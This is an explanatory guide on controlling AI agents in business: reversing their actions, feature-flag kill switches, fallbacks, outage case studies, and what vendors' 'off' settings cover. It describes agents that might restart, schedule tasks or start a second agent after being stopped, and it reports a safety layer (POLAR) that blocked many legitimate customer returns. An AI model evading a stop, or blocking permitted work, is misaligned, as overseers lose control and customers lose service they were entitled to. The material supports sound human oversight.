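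Second, RAC undoes everything in its log. If the agent had correctly updated the claimant's address before it misread the invoice, RAC would undo that update too. Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as the earliest action that conflicts with the corrected instruction. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, their method matched the quality of starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Their method would keep the address update, which came before the mistake, but could still undo correct work done after it.

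Third, RAC starts a rollback when it detects a fault through an error in the agent software or a check the user has written. In the insurer's case, every call succeeded and the handler found the mistake an hour later, so the handler needs a way to start the rollback by hand.

Compensation can also go wrong while it runs. arc42's *saga pattern*, a reference page on software design, describes a payment that times out and then succeeds after the system has already refunded it. The insurer should therefore check with the bank what happened to the original payment before closing the case. arc42 also advises making every compensation safe to repeat, so that a refund request sent twice produces only one refund.

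### Undo as a way to try again

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. They use reverse-order undo for a different purpose. It lets them attempt a repair, check whether the system has improved, and return to the starting point if it has not.

Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity of the fault, which is a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If severity before the attempt was μ(pre) and severity afterwards is μ(post), STRATUS keeps the changes only if the system has not crashed and

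μ(post) ≤ μ(pre)

Severity may rise during an attempt. Moving work off a faulty machine might raise it from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS would keep that result. If an attempt to install a faulty program raised severity from 15 to 30, an undo agent would work back through the list of commands and return the system to a severity of 15.

This guarantee depends on strict rules. STRATUS either refuses an action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can, such as moving a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent change the system at a time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where a system interacts with the outside world.

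An insurer could not adopt all of these rules unchanged. Refusing every action that cannot be undone would stop the agent from emailing anyone, and locking the note while the agent works would keep the adjuster out, which is the problem sagas were meant to solve. Cloud software can also count its unhealthy machines, but the claims platform has no similar metric to trigger an alarm when €2,400 goes to the wrong person.

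### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 cloud faults, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The full system, which undoes a failed attempt before trying again, solved nine. It solved three when it retried without undoing the failed attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. Retrying without undoing probably helped so little because each failed repair left the system in a worse condition. The full system averaged about 14 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt. The test was also small, and all 13 problems came from emulated systems whose state software could restore.

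Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. An agent succeeded if it completed the task or declined it without leaving side effects. An ordinary agent succeeded in 82% of the airline tasks, 90% of the shop tasks and 45% of the telecoms tasks. With RAC, the figures were 97%, 100% and 99%. In the telecoms tests, where the benchmark counted full completions separately, RAC completed 99% of tasks and the ordinary agent completed 1%.

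Perera and colleagues also compared RAC with SagaLLM, an earlier system by Edward Chang and Longling Geng in which a language model plans the whole task in advance, including a compensating action for each step. SagaLLM did about as well as RAC on the overall customer service scores, but it performed poorly when a failure occurred that the task description had not mentioned. In one such test, with the usual limits removed, it made ten new plans and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. With real tools, those compensations could have been actual refunds and letters. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because its published code failed to run and they had to repair it.

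The test closest to the insurer's problem involved booking flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the ordinary agent in none. With the more capable GPT-5.4, all three failed every run. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model invented facts, but three runs are too few to confirm this. RAC's overall results are good, but it succeeded in only two of its six runs on this task.

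### When somebody has changed the record since

RAC logs only the agent's own tool calls, so the adjuster's paragraph would not appear in its log. If the insurer restores the 14:01 version of the note, it removes both the agent's wrong line and the adjuster's paragraph about the cracked ceiling.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of removing an agent's edit from a text file that a second writer had since changed. They ran eight such trials of each method. The second writer had changed a separate paragraph in four of the trials and the same line as the agent in the other four.

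Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. It kept that writer's work in all eight trials, but removed none of the agent's mistakes and left a person to resolve every case.

The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it and the file now. The difference between the first two versions is the agent's edit, and the merge removes only that. In the four trials with separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the later work. It left the file unchanged for a person to resolve in the four trials where both writers had changed the same line.

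The eight trials covered only two situations, each repeated with four variations in characters and line endings, so they provide little evidence of how often merging would succeed in practice. The second writer always finished before the undo began, so the trials didn't test what happens when a person is typing at that moment. A larger sample is hardly needed to show that restoring the whole file is dangerous, because overwriting a file always removes whatever is new in it.

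The adjuster wrote a separate paragraph, so a three-way merge should be able to repair the insurer's note. If the adjuster had instead corrected the amount in the agent's own line, a person would have to resolve the conflict. A merge compares only text, so if the adjuster had written "the invoice doesn't cover the ceiling", the merge would keep that sentence even though the invoice no longer belongs to the claim. The platform should therefore show the merged note to both the adjuster and the handler who requested the undo.

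A button that undoes only the last change is even worse. Waghmare and Sufi tried the equivalent in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. An agent saved a version, and a colleague saved another on top of it. The undo command then removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's. On the insurer's platform, the same button pressed at 15:10 would delete the ceiling and keep the invoice.

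Databases can use a simpler safeguard: the undo restores a field's old value only if the field still contains what the agent wrote. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored the right value when somebody had since edited a different row. When somebody had edited the same row, the undo left the newer value in place. An insurer could use this check for a claim's status or reserve, where there is no text to merge.

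### Undo windows

Each undo works only for a limited time, called its undo window. If the insurer had held outgoing emails for an hour and a quarter, the handler could have deleted this one at 15:10, before the claimant saw it. If the insurer had sent all payments at the end of the day, the handler could also have cancelled the €2,400 payment. But with these delays, every claimant would wait longer for money and news, including the great majority whose claims the agent handled correctly.

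The insurer can choose a different delay for each action. A claimant who needs emergency accommodation should not have to wait until evening for a payment, but delaying a routine confirmation email by an hour does little harm. The insurer can also order the steps so that the hardest one to undo comes last. arc42 warns that a system cannot retract an email or payout it has sent too early in a saga. If the agent had waited to email the claimant until the payment could no longer be cancelled, the handler could have cancelled the payment without having to explain anything.

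The window for undoing an edit to a record depends on how long the platform keeps old versions. If the platform deletes them after 30 days and the insurer finds a mistake after that, in a quarterly audit, an edit that was once R1 can no longer be restored. Someone's actions can also close a window early, as when the claimant spends the money.

Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field for undo windows, but their experiments did not test what happens when a saved copy expires. For each action, a customer should ask the vendor how long the undo window lasts, when it starts, and whether the screen shows how much time is left. An undo button that stays visible after the time runs out is likely to mislead a hurried handler.

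### Checking for an undo before the action

Before the agent acts, the insurer could also check whether the action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes an action, the system searches those descriptions for a sequence of steps that would undo it, checks the steps against the current data, and scores each step from 0 to 1.

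A step with an exact inverse scores w, the describer's confidence in that inverse. A step that only compensates loses part of its score:

score = w × (1 − loss)

A step with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 for a cancellation fee would score 0.855. Irreversible actions and those with outside effects score zero. A sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one email from the insurer's agent would bring a whole sequence down to zero. In the version that Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR refused any sequence that scored below 0.80.

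Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the same three kinds of customer service used to test RAC. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service type. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail scores mostly fell, and one model's dropped from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model 150 times from processing returns of delivered goods, and customers may have wanted many of those returns.

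It is also unclear whether searching for an undo helped. In another airline test, Kang and colleagues removed most of the descriptions, so POLAR refused nearly every change. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from acting. Kang and colleagues did not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, or run the undo sequences to see whether they worked.

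POLAR can also prompt the user to confirm an action it would otherwise refuse, though Kang and colleagues had no reliable results for that option. Confirmation would suit the insurer better than refusal, because the agent's job is to make payments and send emails. The handler in the example saw only the agent's note. A label beside the approval button reading "no way to recall this email" would at least have warned the handler that sending it was irreversible.

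### How much undo exists

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to other software. They labelled 333 of the tools R0, mostly because they only read information. They labelled 115 as irreversible, which is 21.5% of all the tools and more than half of the 203 that change anything. They labelled only 31 as restorable and 18 as compensable.

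These counts are draft judgments made with the help of AI. One of the two authors reviewed a sample of 148 ratings, also with AI suggestions, and agreed with the original labels on 75. The reviewer rated 67 of the others higher on the scale and six lower. The sample included all 31 tools originally labelled restorable, but the reviewer gave only two tools in the sample that rating. The reviewer often made different assumptions about who might have seen a change or who could reverse it. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, and exact restoration may be even rarer than the labels suggest.

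Customers also can't rely on the labels that come with the tools. The protocol lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but has no label for an action that someone can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the makers' labels with their own for 481 tools, and for 61 of these, the choice of label would change whether the agent had to ask a person first.

Research on agents that keep information between tasks has paid little attention to undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and related systems and found that 27 offered some form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it required, after stored information was corrupted.

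The figure of 27 is approximate. Two people independently checked part of the collection, and they agreed on 11 of the 19 works that either counted as offering rollback. The total also combines correcting an agent's memory, undoing a partly finished task and reversing an effect in the outside world. Recovering the €2,400 would require the last of these, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer than the total suggests.

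Evidence from working businesses is even scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on the reliability of cloud and AI software, found that evidence for practices such as agent rollback came mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found one study of agent applications in actual use.

An insurer can partly test the undo control itself by repeating the invoice mistake on a test copy of the platform. The agent edits a note, makes a dummy payment and emails a test address. A colleague then adds a paragraph to the note. After a handler presses undo, the agent's line should be gone but the colleague's paragraph should remain. The platform should list the payment and the email as unresolved until somebody deals with them. Repeating the test with the bank connection switched off would show whether the platform reports a failed refund or marks the case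 as fixed.

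## Switching off one AI feature while other services keep running

The insurer can undo the effects of one invoice matched to the wrong claim, but if the agent makes the same mistake 40 times a day, the insurer needs to stop the agent, preferably without losing the summaries and the triage score. Vendors can build this control with a feature flag, a setting that the software checks as it runs to turn one function on or off for chosen customers or users. Changing the setting takes seconds. Most of the work is finding out which other systems need the feature's output and what they will do without it.

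### How a feature flag works

Software with a feature flag contains two paths, and the flag determines which one runs. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, explains that both paths are already installed, so nobody has to release a new version to change from one to the other. Switching off the triage score might work like this:

1. An administrator sets the triage flag to "off" on a settings page, and the flag service stores the change.
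2. The vendor's servers receive the change, either because the flag service pushes it to them or because they ask for updates at intervals.
3. A claim arrives. Before running the triage model, the platform requests the flag's value and supplies details such as the type of claim and the handler's team.
4. The value is "off", so the platform skips the model and takes the other path, such as sending the claim straight to a handler.

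Until the last server has received the new setting, some claims will still get a score. The timing of the check in step 3 also matters, especially for an agent. If the platform checks the flag only when the agent starts a batch of 200 payments, the agent will finish the batch even if the administrator switches it off partway through. The platform should check the flag before every payment.

Sometimes the check itself fails. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard for these checks, requires the software to supply a default value with each request and to use it if anything goes wrong. This keeps the claims platform running when the flag service breaks down. But a programmer wrote the default into the code, perhaps years earlier, and it may not match the current setting. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes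 this mismatch at the delivery company DoorDash. If the default for triage is "on", a fault in the flag service could turn triage back on after the insurer had switched it off. The safer default for an agent that makes payments is "off".

The word "disable" can also mislead an administrator. *Evaluation reasons and error codes*, from the internet company Cloudflare, says that a disabled flag in its flag service returns the default setting and ignores any rules for particular users. If the default is "on", disabling the flag turns the feature on for everyone. The service also returns a reason with each value, such as a matching rule, a disabled flag, a stored copy or an error. An insurer could ask its vendor to log that reason beside each claim, to show whether a score is missing because somebody switched the feature off or because the check failed.

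### Choosing how much to switch off

The platform supplies details with each request, so a single flag can have different values for different people or claims:

| Scope | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| One user | A trainee works without the triage score while learning to read claim files |
| One team | The team testing a new claims process works without triage for a month |
| One use case | Triage is off for water damage but on for theft |
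| One customer | Triage is off for the whole insurer |
| Everyone | The vendor switches triage off for all its customers |

Switching off triage for a single claim type causes less disruption, but the insurer has to know which claim types the fault affects. Triage version 7.3 mistook sudden leaks for slow ones, so switching it off for water damage would have stopped those errors and kept the score for theft and fire, but nobody knew that on the first morning. When the cause is unclear, an administrator can switch triage off for the whole insurer and then restore it one claim type at a time.

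The scope of the switch-off should match the fault. If AI triage is scoring water damage claims incorrectly but the administrator switches it off for only one team, any of those claims that move to another team will get a faulty score.

Vendors use many flags only while releasing a feature and then remove them. Hodgson distinguishes these from long-lived "kill switches", which let operators turn off less important functions when a system is performing poorly. One online retailer that Hodgson advised kept flags so that it could switch off many minor features just before a popular product went on sale. The insurer needs the long-lived kind because it may want to switch off triage two years after the vendor released it.

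### Finding what the switch-off will disturb

In May 2025, disabling a single flag disrupted about a dozen services at Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag that controlled how virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software) report their state to other components. With the flag off, machines that Google was reclaiming, as some rentals allow, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog grew until it slowed the creation of all types of machine in some regions, along with the other services that needed new machines.

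The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Monitoring alerted Google's engineers after 45 minutes, but more than six hours passed before they began to reverse the change. The reversal took 26 minutes, far less time than finding the cause. A list of the components that relied on those state reports might have shortened the search.

Before the insurer needs to switch off triage, it should list every service that uses the score, find out what each does when the score is missing, and decide what it should do instead:

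| Service | What it does without a score | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers' work list | Shows claims in order of arrival | The same, with urgent claims marked by hand |
| Payment agent | Reads the blank as zero, which looks like a safe claim | Pay only after a handler's decision |
| Specialist referral | Refers nobody | Let handlers refer claims using a checklist |
| Fraud check | Stops with an error | Run without the score |
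| Finance system | Leaves the reserve blank | Use a standard reserve for each claim type |

The payment agent is the most dangerous entry because nothing would appear to be broken. The platform recommends denial for high scores, so if the agent read a missing score as zero, it would treat that as a reason to pay.

The platform's record of which systems used each recommendation is a good starting point for this list, but it will miss any system that doesn't log its use, such as a spreadsheet that a manager fills from the platform every Monday. Dependencies can also be indirect. If triage uses the summaries and the payment agent uses the triage score, switching off the summary writer could affect payments. The insurer can check its list by switching off each feature in a test copy of the platform and running a day's claims through it.

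### Four fallbacks

The insurer can replace a missing feature in four ways, and may need more than one at once:

| Fallback | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last good version | A new version has introduced a fault | The old version may no longer be available |
| Fixed rules | Many cases are simple and alike | The rules miss unusual cases |
| Staff | Cases need judgment | There may not be enough people |
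| No output | The feature is only a convenience | Other work may depend on the output |

Returning to the last good version is usually the least disruptive choice, because triage version 7.2 could score all 1,000 daily claims while the vendor repaired 7.3. Going back would not help if the fault were in the claims data that both versions read. The old version may also depend on a model that its developer has withdrawn. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of controls over AI models in use, records that OpenAI announces model retirements in advance but gives no fixed period of notice, and leaves customers to arrange the move to another model. The insurer should ask its vendor how long version 7.2 will keep working after 7.3 is released.

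Fixed rules are easier to predict than a model. One rule might approve any claim under €300 that has a receipt and no earlier claim in the same year. Another might send every claim involving an injury to a specialist. The insurer has to keep these rules up to date while AI triage is working. Otherwise, when a fault forces it to use them, they may refer to a policy it no longer sells.

Suppose the rules can settle 400 of the day's 1,000 claims. Handlers have to assess the other 600 without a score, which takes six minutes each:

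600 claims × 6 minutes = 3,600 minutes = 60 staff hours a day

That is a full day's work for eight people at seven and a half hours each. If the insurer can spare only 40 hours a day, handlers will assess 400 of those claims and leave 200, so 1,000 will be waiting after five working days. Without the fixed rules the insurer would need 100 hours a day, so a few simple rules save the daily work of five or six people.

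Having no output works better for the summary writer than for triage, because handlers can still open the file. It works badly when the organisation has a duty to do the work. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* reports an example from Robert Kirk, the head of a data consultancy. A large broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its clients, reviewed emails for possible violations. Employees had spent months agreeing on a list of words and phrases that the system should flag. The firm then added a language-processing platform, and one of the platform's functions began flagging related language that wasn't on the list.

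The system produced millions of flagged items, far more than the staff could review. The firm shut it down, but somebody still had to review the emails. A separate switch for the language function might have let the firm go back to the approved list. Kirk doesn't name the firm or describe how it cleared the emails, so the account is more useful as a warning than as evidence of how often this happens.

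Customers can have good reason to switch off a feature that produces too much output, even before anyone knows whether the output is wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses were reporting too many.

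In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts that the model's scores would produce at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

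The figures support the nurses' complaint about volume. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy or measure what happened to patients after the pause, so the study doesn't show whether switching off the alerts helped patients. Some of the increase was probably reasonable, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff have no time to respond. The insurer could watch for the same problem by setting a limit on specialist referrals. If triage normally refers 50 claims a day and suddenly refers 150, someone should investigate before the specialists fall behind.

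### Fail stale, fail open and fail closed

A feature can also stop working without anyone switching it off, so the vendor has to decide in advance what happens to the work if it does. Engineers distinguish three options. A system that fails stale keeps using the last configuration known to work. One that fails open lets the work continue without the feature. One that fails closed stops the work until the feature recovers.

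The summary writer can fail open, because a claim without a summary just takes longer to read. The payment agent should fail closed, because a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one. Failing stale would suit a table of typical repair costs, which changes slowly, but would be dangerous for a list of bank accounts that the insurer has frozen.

For triage, "fail open" is too vague. An unscored claim could go to a handler or straight to the payment agent, and processing would continue either way. The insurer should ask the vendor exactly where the claim goes.

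Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 shows how much can depend on this choice. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its bot detector uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and customers use the scores to block unwanted bots. The model needs a file listing its inputs. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers.

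Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports that Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, which caused the query that built the detector's input file to return duplicate rows. The detector normally used about 60 inputs and had room for 200, but the new file contained more than 200, so the software crashed. Because the detector ran inside the program that handled customers' traffic, visitors to many websites got an error page from about 11:20.

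The cause was hard to identify because the network kept failing and recovering. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate systems, also went down by coincidence, and engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by returning two services to an earlier version of the traffic program. At 14:24 they stopped the detector's file from updating, and by 14:30 they had replaced it with an earlier good copy. Most traffic then recovered, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06.

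During the outage, many customers could not change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, which had also failed. Customers without an active session had trouble logging in from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the system. Some customers might therefore have been unable to switch off their bot-blocking rules.

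Websites on an older version of the traffic program stayed up, but the detector gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots blocked many real visitors. The insurer's payment agent could misread a missing triage score in the same way, but it would then pay claims it should have held.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published a month later, identifies two points where the company could have contained the fault. The detector could have rejected the bad file and used safe default settings. Failing that, the traffic program could have let requests through without a proper bot score. Either choice would have weakened bot detection for a few hours, which most customers would surely have preferred to a website that didn't load.

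### Stopping an agent with work in progress

An agent needs more than a flag check, because it may be halfway through a task when somebody switches it off. Suppose an administrator stops the insurer's payment agent at 16:00, when it has 12 claims in hand. A safe halt would treat them according to how far the agent had got:

- It has not started on five claims, so the platform returns them to the handlers.
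- It has drafted letters for four, so the platform marks the drafts as unsent and cancels any scheduled sending.
- It has paid two but not updated their records, so the platform records the payments.
- It has sent a payment instruction for the last claim, but the bank has not replied. The platform marks the claim as uncertain and blocks further payment until someone has checked with the bank.

The platform should set a time limit for this tidying up, perhaps two minutes, and then stop the agent regardless. If the agent is sending money to the wrong people, the administrator needs to skip the tidying up and stop the agent at once. Staff will then have to work out the state of each claim from the logs and fix any problems the agent caused.

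The administrator also has to prevent the agent from starting again. Some software automatically restarts programs that stop, and the agent may have scheduled a task for 18:00 or started a second agent. To stop the agent reliably, the administrator needs to block restarts, cancel scheduled tasks and withdraw the agent's permission to use the bank connection.

Security companies have begun to sell this kind of control separately from the agents. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an 'off switch' for misbehaving AI agents*. An authorised administrator can use it to stop a running agent, block the agent from restarting on a chosen computer or group of computers, and cut off its access to the customer's network. The product records each action in an audit trail.

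At launch, CrowdStrike could stop an agent at a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, and it promised to "soon" add a way to stop the agent on the computer where it runs. This matters if an agent can still change files on its own machine after losing its connection. An insurer whose agent runs on the vendor's servers would also need to check whether CrowdStrike's software could reach it.

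CrowdStrike's announcement does not explain what happens to unfinished work. Cutting off the network first could make matters worse for the two claims the agent had paid but not recorded, because the agent could no longer update them. If there is time, the insurer should let the agent record what it has done before cutting its connection.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, arguing that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, stopping it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Parnes may have a commercial interest in that view, but it fits the insurer's mistaken €2,400 payment, which only a handler noticed.

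Other products offer narrower or faster controls. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a JetStream Security product that disables a single agent without disrupting other AI work, and a Straiker product that can withdraw an agent's access to particular tools. Trust3 AI's product can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set level. An automatic stop would save time at night, but a false alarm could hold up every payment until morning. None of these articles reports an independent test of the products.

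### When the off switch fails

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its first outage, Cloudflare broke part of its network by turning off an internal testing tool. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its engineers were gradually increasing the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The testing tool could not handle the larger size, and the engineers turned it off because nobody needed it at that moment and it had no effect on customers' traffic.

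They followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked in several earlier incidents. But the testing tool relied on an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on that type of rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, found none and returned an error.

The engineers had made the change through a system that updates every server within seconds. Errors began at 08:47 UTC and had spread fully a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers had restored all traffic by 09:12. The fault had been in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, it affected the customers on the older traffic program who also used a particular set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

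The engineers were right that customers did not need the testing tool, but another part of the software needed its results. The insurer's list is meant for finding this kind of dependency. The kill switch's earlier successes were weak evidence that it would work this time, because they involved other types of rule.

The flag service can fail too. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flag services to other companies. LaunchDarkly reports that affected customers could not change their flags by logging in or through its programming interface. During the recovery, a change by its engineers caused a second failure, in which about 99% of connections from customers' servers worldwide produced errors.

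One affected customer was FireHydrant, which makes incident-management software. Its *Service Status Update* (2025) lists flag checks among the functions disrupted when LaunchDarkly became unreachable. An insurer whose vendor relies on an outside flag service could lose its off switch during a widespread outage, when it most wants one. The insurer should have another way to stop the agent, such as asking the bank to block the agent's access.

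Flags can also cause problems as they age. Chandratre and Datar report that DoorDash had more than 56,000 flags and created about 2,300 more each month, and that 1,659 were stale in May 2026. A stale flag can keep old code ready to run long after people have forgotten what it does. They cite a trading firm that reused an old flag during an update and set off unintended trades within 45 minutes, a mistake that cost $460 million.

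Removing stale flags reduces that danger, but a vendor could remove a kill switch by accident. DoorDash treats a flag as stale if nobody has changed it for 90 days, the code still refers to it, nobody has archived or retired it, and it is not on a list of exceptions. A kill switch that nobody has used for 90 days would meet all these conditions unless someone had added it to the list. The insurer should ask its vendor to protect kill switches from this cleanup and to keep testing the fallbacks behind them.

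### How fast a switch-off should spread

Cloudflare's repairs, finished in 2026, address the main causes of both outages. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually, starting with non-paying customers for some services, and automatically reverses changes that cause errors. Where possible, systems that receive a file they cannot read keep using the last good one (fail stale). For cases where no good earlier file exists, Cloudflare has chosen whether to let traffic through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Cloudflare estimates that a repeat of the November fault would reach only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it.

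An emergency switch is meant to stop something everywhere at once, which conflicts with gradual release. If the insurer's agent is paying the wrong people, a switch that takes half an hour to reach every server will let many more payments through. But an instant switch can spread its own fault just as quickly, as Cloudflare found in December. The best compromise is probably to test the switch gradually in advance and still be able to use it at full speed. If the insurer has already switched triage off for one team, then for half the company, it has more reason to trust the switch in an emergency.

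Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows that recovery can be difficult even when an off switch works. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the fault, which was in the system that checks whether requests are authorised and within customers' limits. A policy change with blank fields made the checking program crash repeatedly around the world. Google had built a "red button" to turn off the faulty part, and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes. But in one large region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

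Google plans to let requests through when one of these checks fails. That seems sensible for a limit on how many requests a customer can make, but would be risky for a check on whether the customer is allowed to see the data.

The insurer could overload its own systems in the same way when it switches triage back on. If 1,000 claims are waiting, it should release them in batches so the model and the payment system can keep up and handlers can check some of the first results.

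### Practising a switch-off

Cloudflare's security tools ran on its own network, so during the outages some engineers could not reach the systems they needed to repair. The company has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. On 7 April 2026, after exercises with small teams, more than 200 people practised using them in a drill. Cloudflare described the drill as preparation for working under pressure, but its account gives no results, such as how long engineers took to gain access or which backups failed.

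The insurer can run a much smaller drill, such as switching off triage for one team on a quiet afternoon, with the vendor's knowledge and extra handlers available. It should record how long the last server takes to stop producing scores, which other services report errors, whether any claim is paid without a decision, and how quickly the backlog grows. The six minutes per claim in the staffing calculation is only an estimate until handlers have tried working without the score.

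Each feature needs its own drill, because a successful drill for triage does not prove that the insurer can switch off the payment agent. The agent's drill should use dummy payments, including one that the bank has not yet confirmed. In another drill, the team should assume that the vendor's settings page is unreachable. During Cloudflare's November outage, customers who already had an API token did not need to log in through the broken page. An insurer that keeps such a token should store it securely, check that it hasn't expired, and make sure someone on duty on a Friday evening knows how to use it.

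## What an "off" setting covers, and what a contract must add

An administrator usually switches off an AI feature by clearing a box on a settings page. This may stop the model, or it may only hide a button while the software keeps sending data to the model. The insurer can find out which by running a drill on its claims platform. But its claims handlers also use ordinary office software, whose vendors are unlikely to arrange a drill for one customer.

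Seven questions help to establish what "off" means in any product. For the claims platform's summary writer, they might be:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Who does the setting cover? | Every handler, or only one office? |
| Does data still reach the model? | Does the platform still send claim files to it? |
| How long does the change take? | When will the last handler stop getting summaries? |
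| Do updates undo it? | Could the next release bring summaries back under a new name? |
| Can people reach the feature from another product? | Can a handler ask for a summary in the mobile app? |
| What else stops working? | Does searching the claim file depend on the same setting? |
| What proves that the feature is off? | Which records would satisfy an auditor? |

Vendors answer many of these questions on their help pages. They change these pages without notice, so the insurer should keep a dated copy of any page it relies on.

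### Who and what the setting covers

The workplace chat service Slack lets administrators manage each AI feature separately, including conversation summaries, file summaries and translations. On the Pro, Business+ and Enterprise Select plans, they can allow a feature for everyone or no one. On Enterprise Grid and Enterprise+, they can also allow or exclude particular people and groups. An insurer that wanted to turn off summaries only for the team handling injury claims would need one of those two plans.

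The word "AI" may cover less than a customer expects. In the Firefox browser, one switch blocks all current and future generative AI features, such as chatbots and page translation, and the user can then allow individual ones again. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* explains that blocking a feature that runs on the user's computer also removes any model already downloaded for it. But the switch doesn't cover older kinds of machine learning that classify, rank or personalise, and it doesn't stop browser extensions from using outside AI services.

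The insurer's summary writer counts as AI under Mozilla's definition, but the triage score might not. If the insurer asked its vendor for a switch that turned off "all AI", the switch could leave triage running. Listing the features by name is safer.

Some AI features have no off switch. Avetta, which sells software for managing contractors and suppliers, lets customers decide whether to use AI summaries, chatbots and recommendations. It also runs AI in the background for tasks such as data processing and quality checks, which are "not individually configurable or subject to opt-out". Avetta applies the same data protection rules to both kinds of feature. That may satisfy many customers, but a customer that has promised its own clients not to process their data with AI would have to keep the data off the platform or negotiate an exception.

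### What the model can still read

On 22 April 2026, Google launched Workspace Intelligence, which searches an organisation's email, files, calendars and chats to give the Gemini assistant more context. Administrators can turn off each source, but Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) recommends leaving them all on.

Turning off a source stops Gemini from searching it. However, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*, Gemini can still use a file that the user names or has open. If the insurer turns off Drive, Google's file storage, to keep medical reports away from Gemini, Gemini can still read any report that a handler has open when asking it a question.

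Administrators on some Workspace plans can also remove Gemini from a service such as Drive and Docs. Google warns that a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet stored in Drive. The separate Gemini app and the research tool NotebookLM have their own controls. The insurer would have to turn off every AI feature or app that a handler could use to query the medical reports, or keep the reports somewhere else.

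Slack has a different gap. On the Enterprise+ plan, administrators can stop AI features from reading chosen channels, but members can still use Slackbot, Slack's AI assistant, to post messages there, according to Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists*. The restriction protects the channel's contents but doesn't prevent a wrong message from appearing there. For any AI feature that can act, the insurer should ask separately whether the setting blocks reading and whether it blocks writing.

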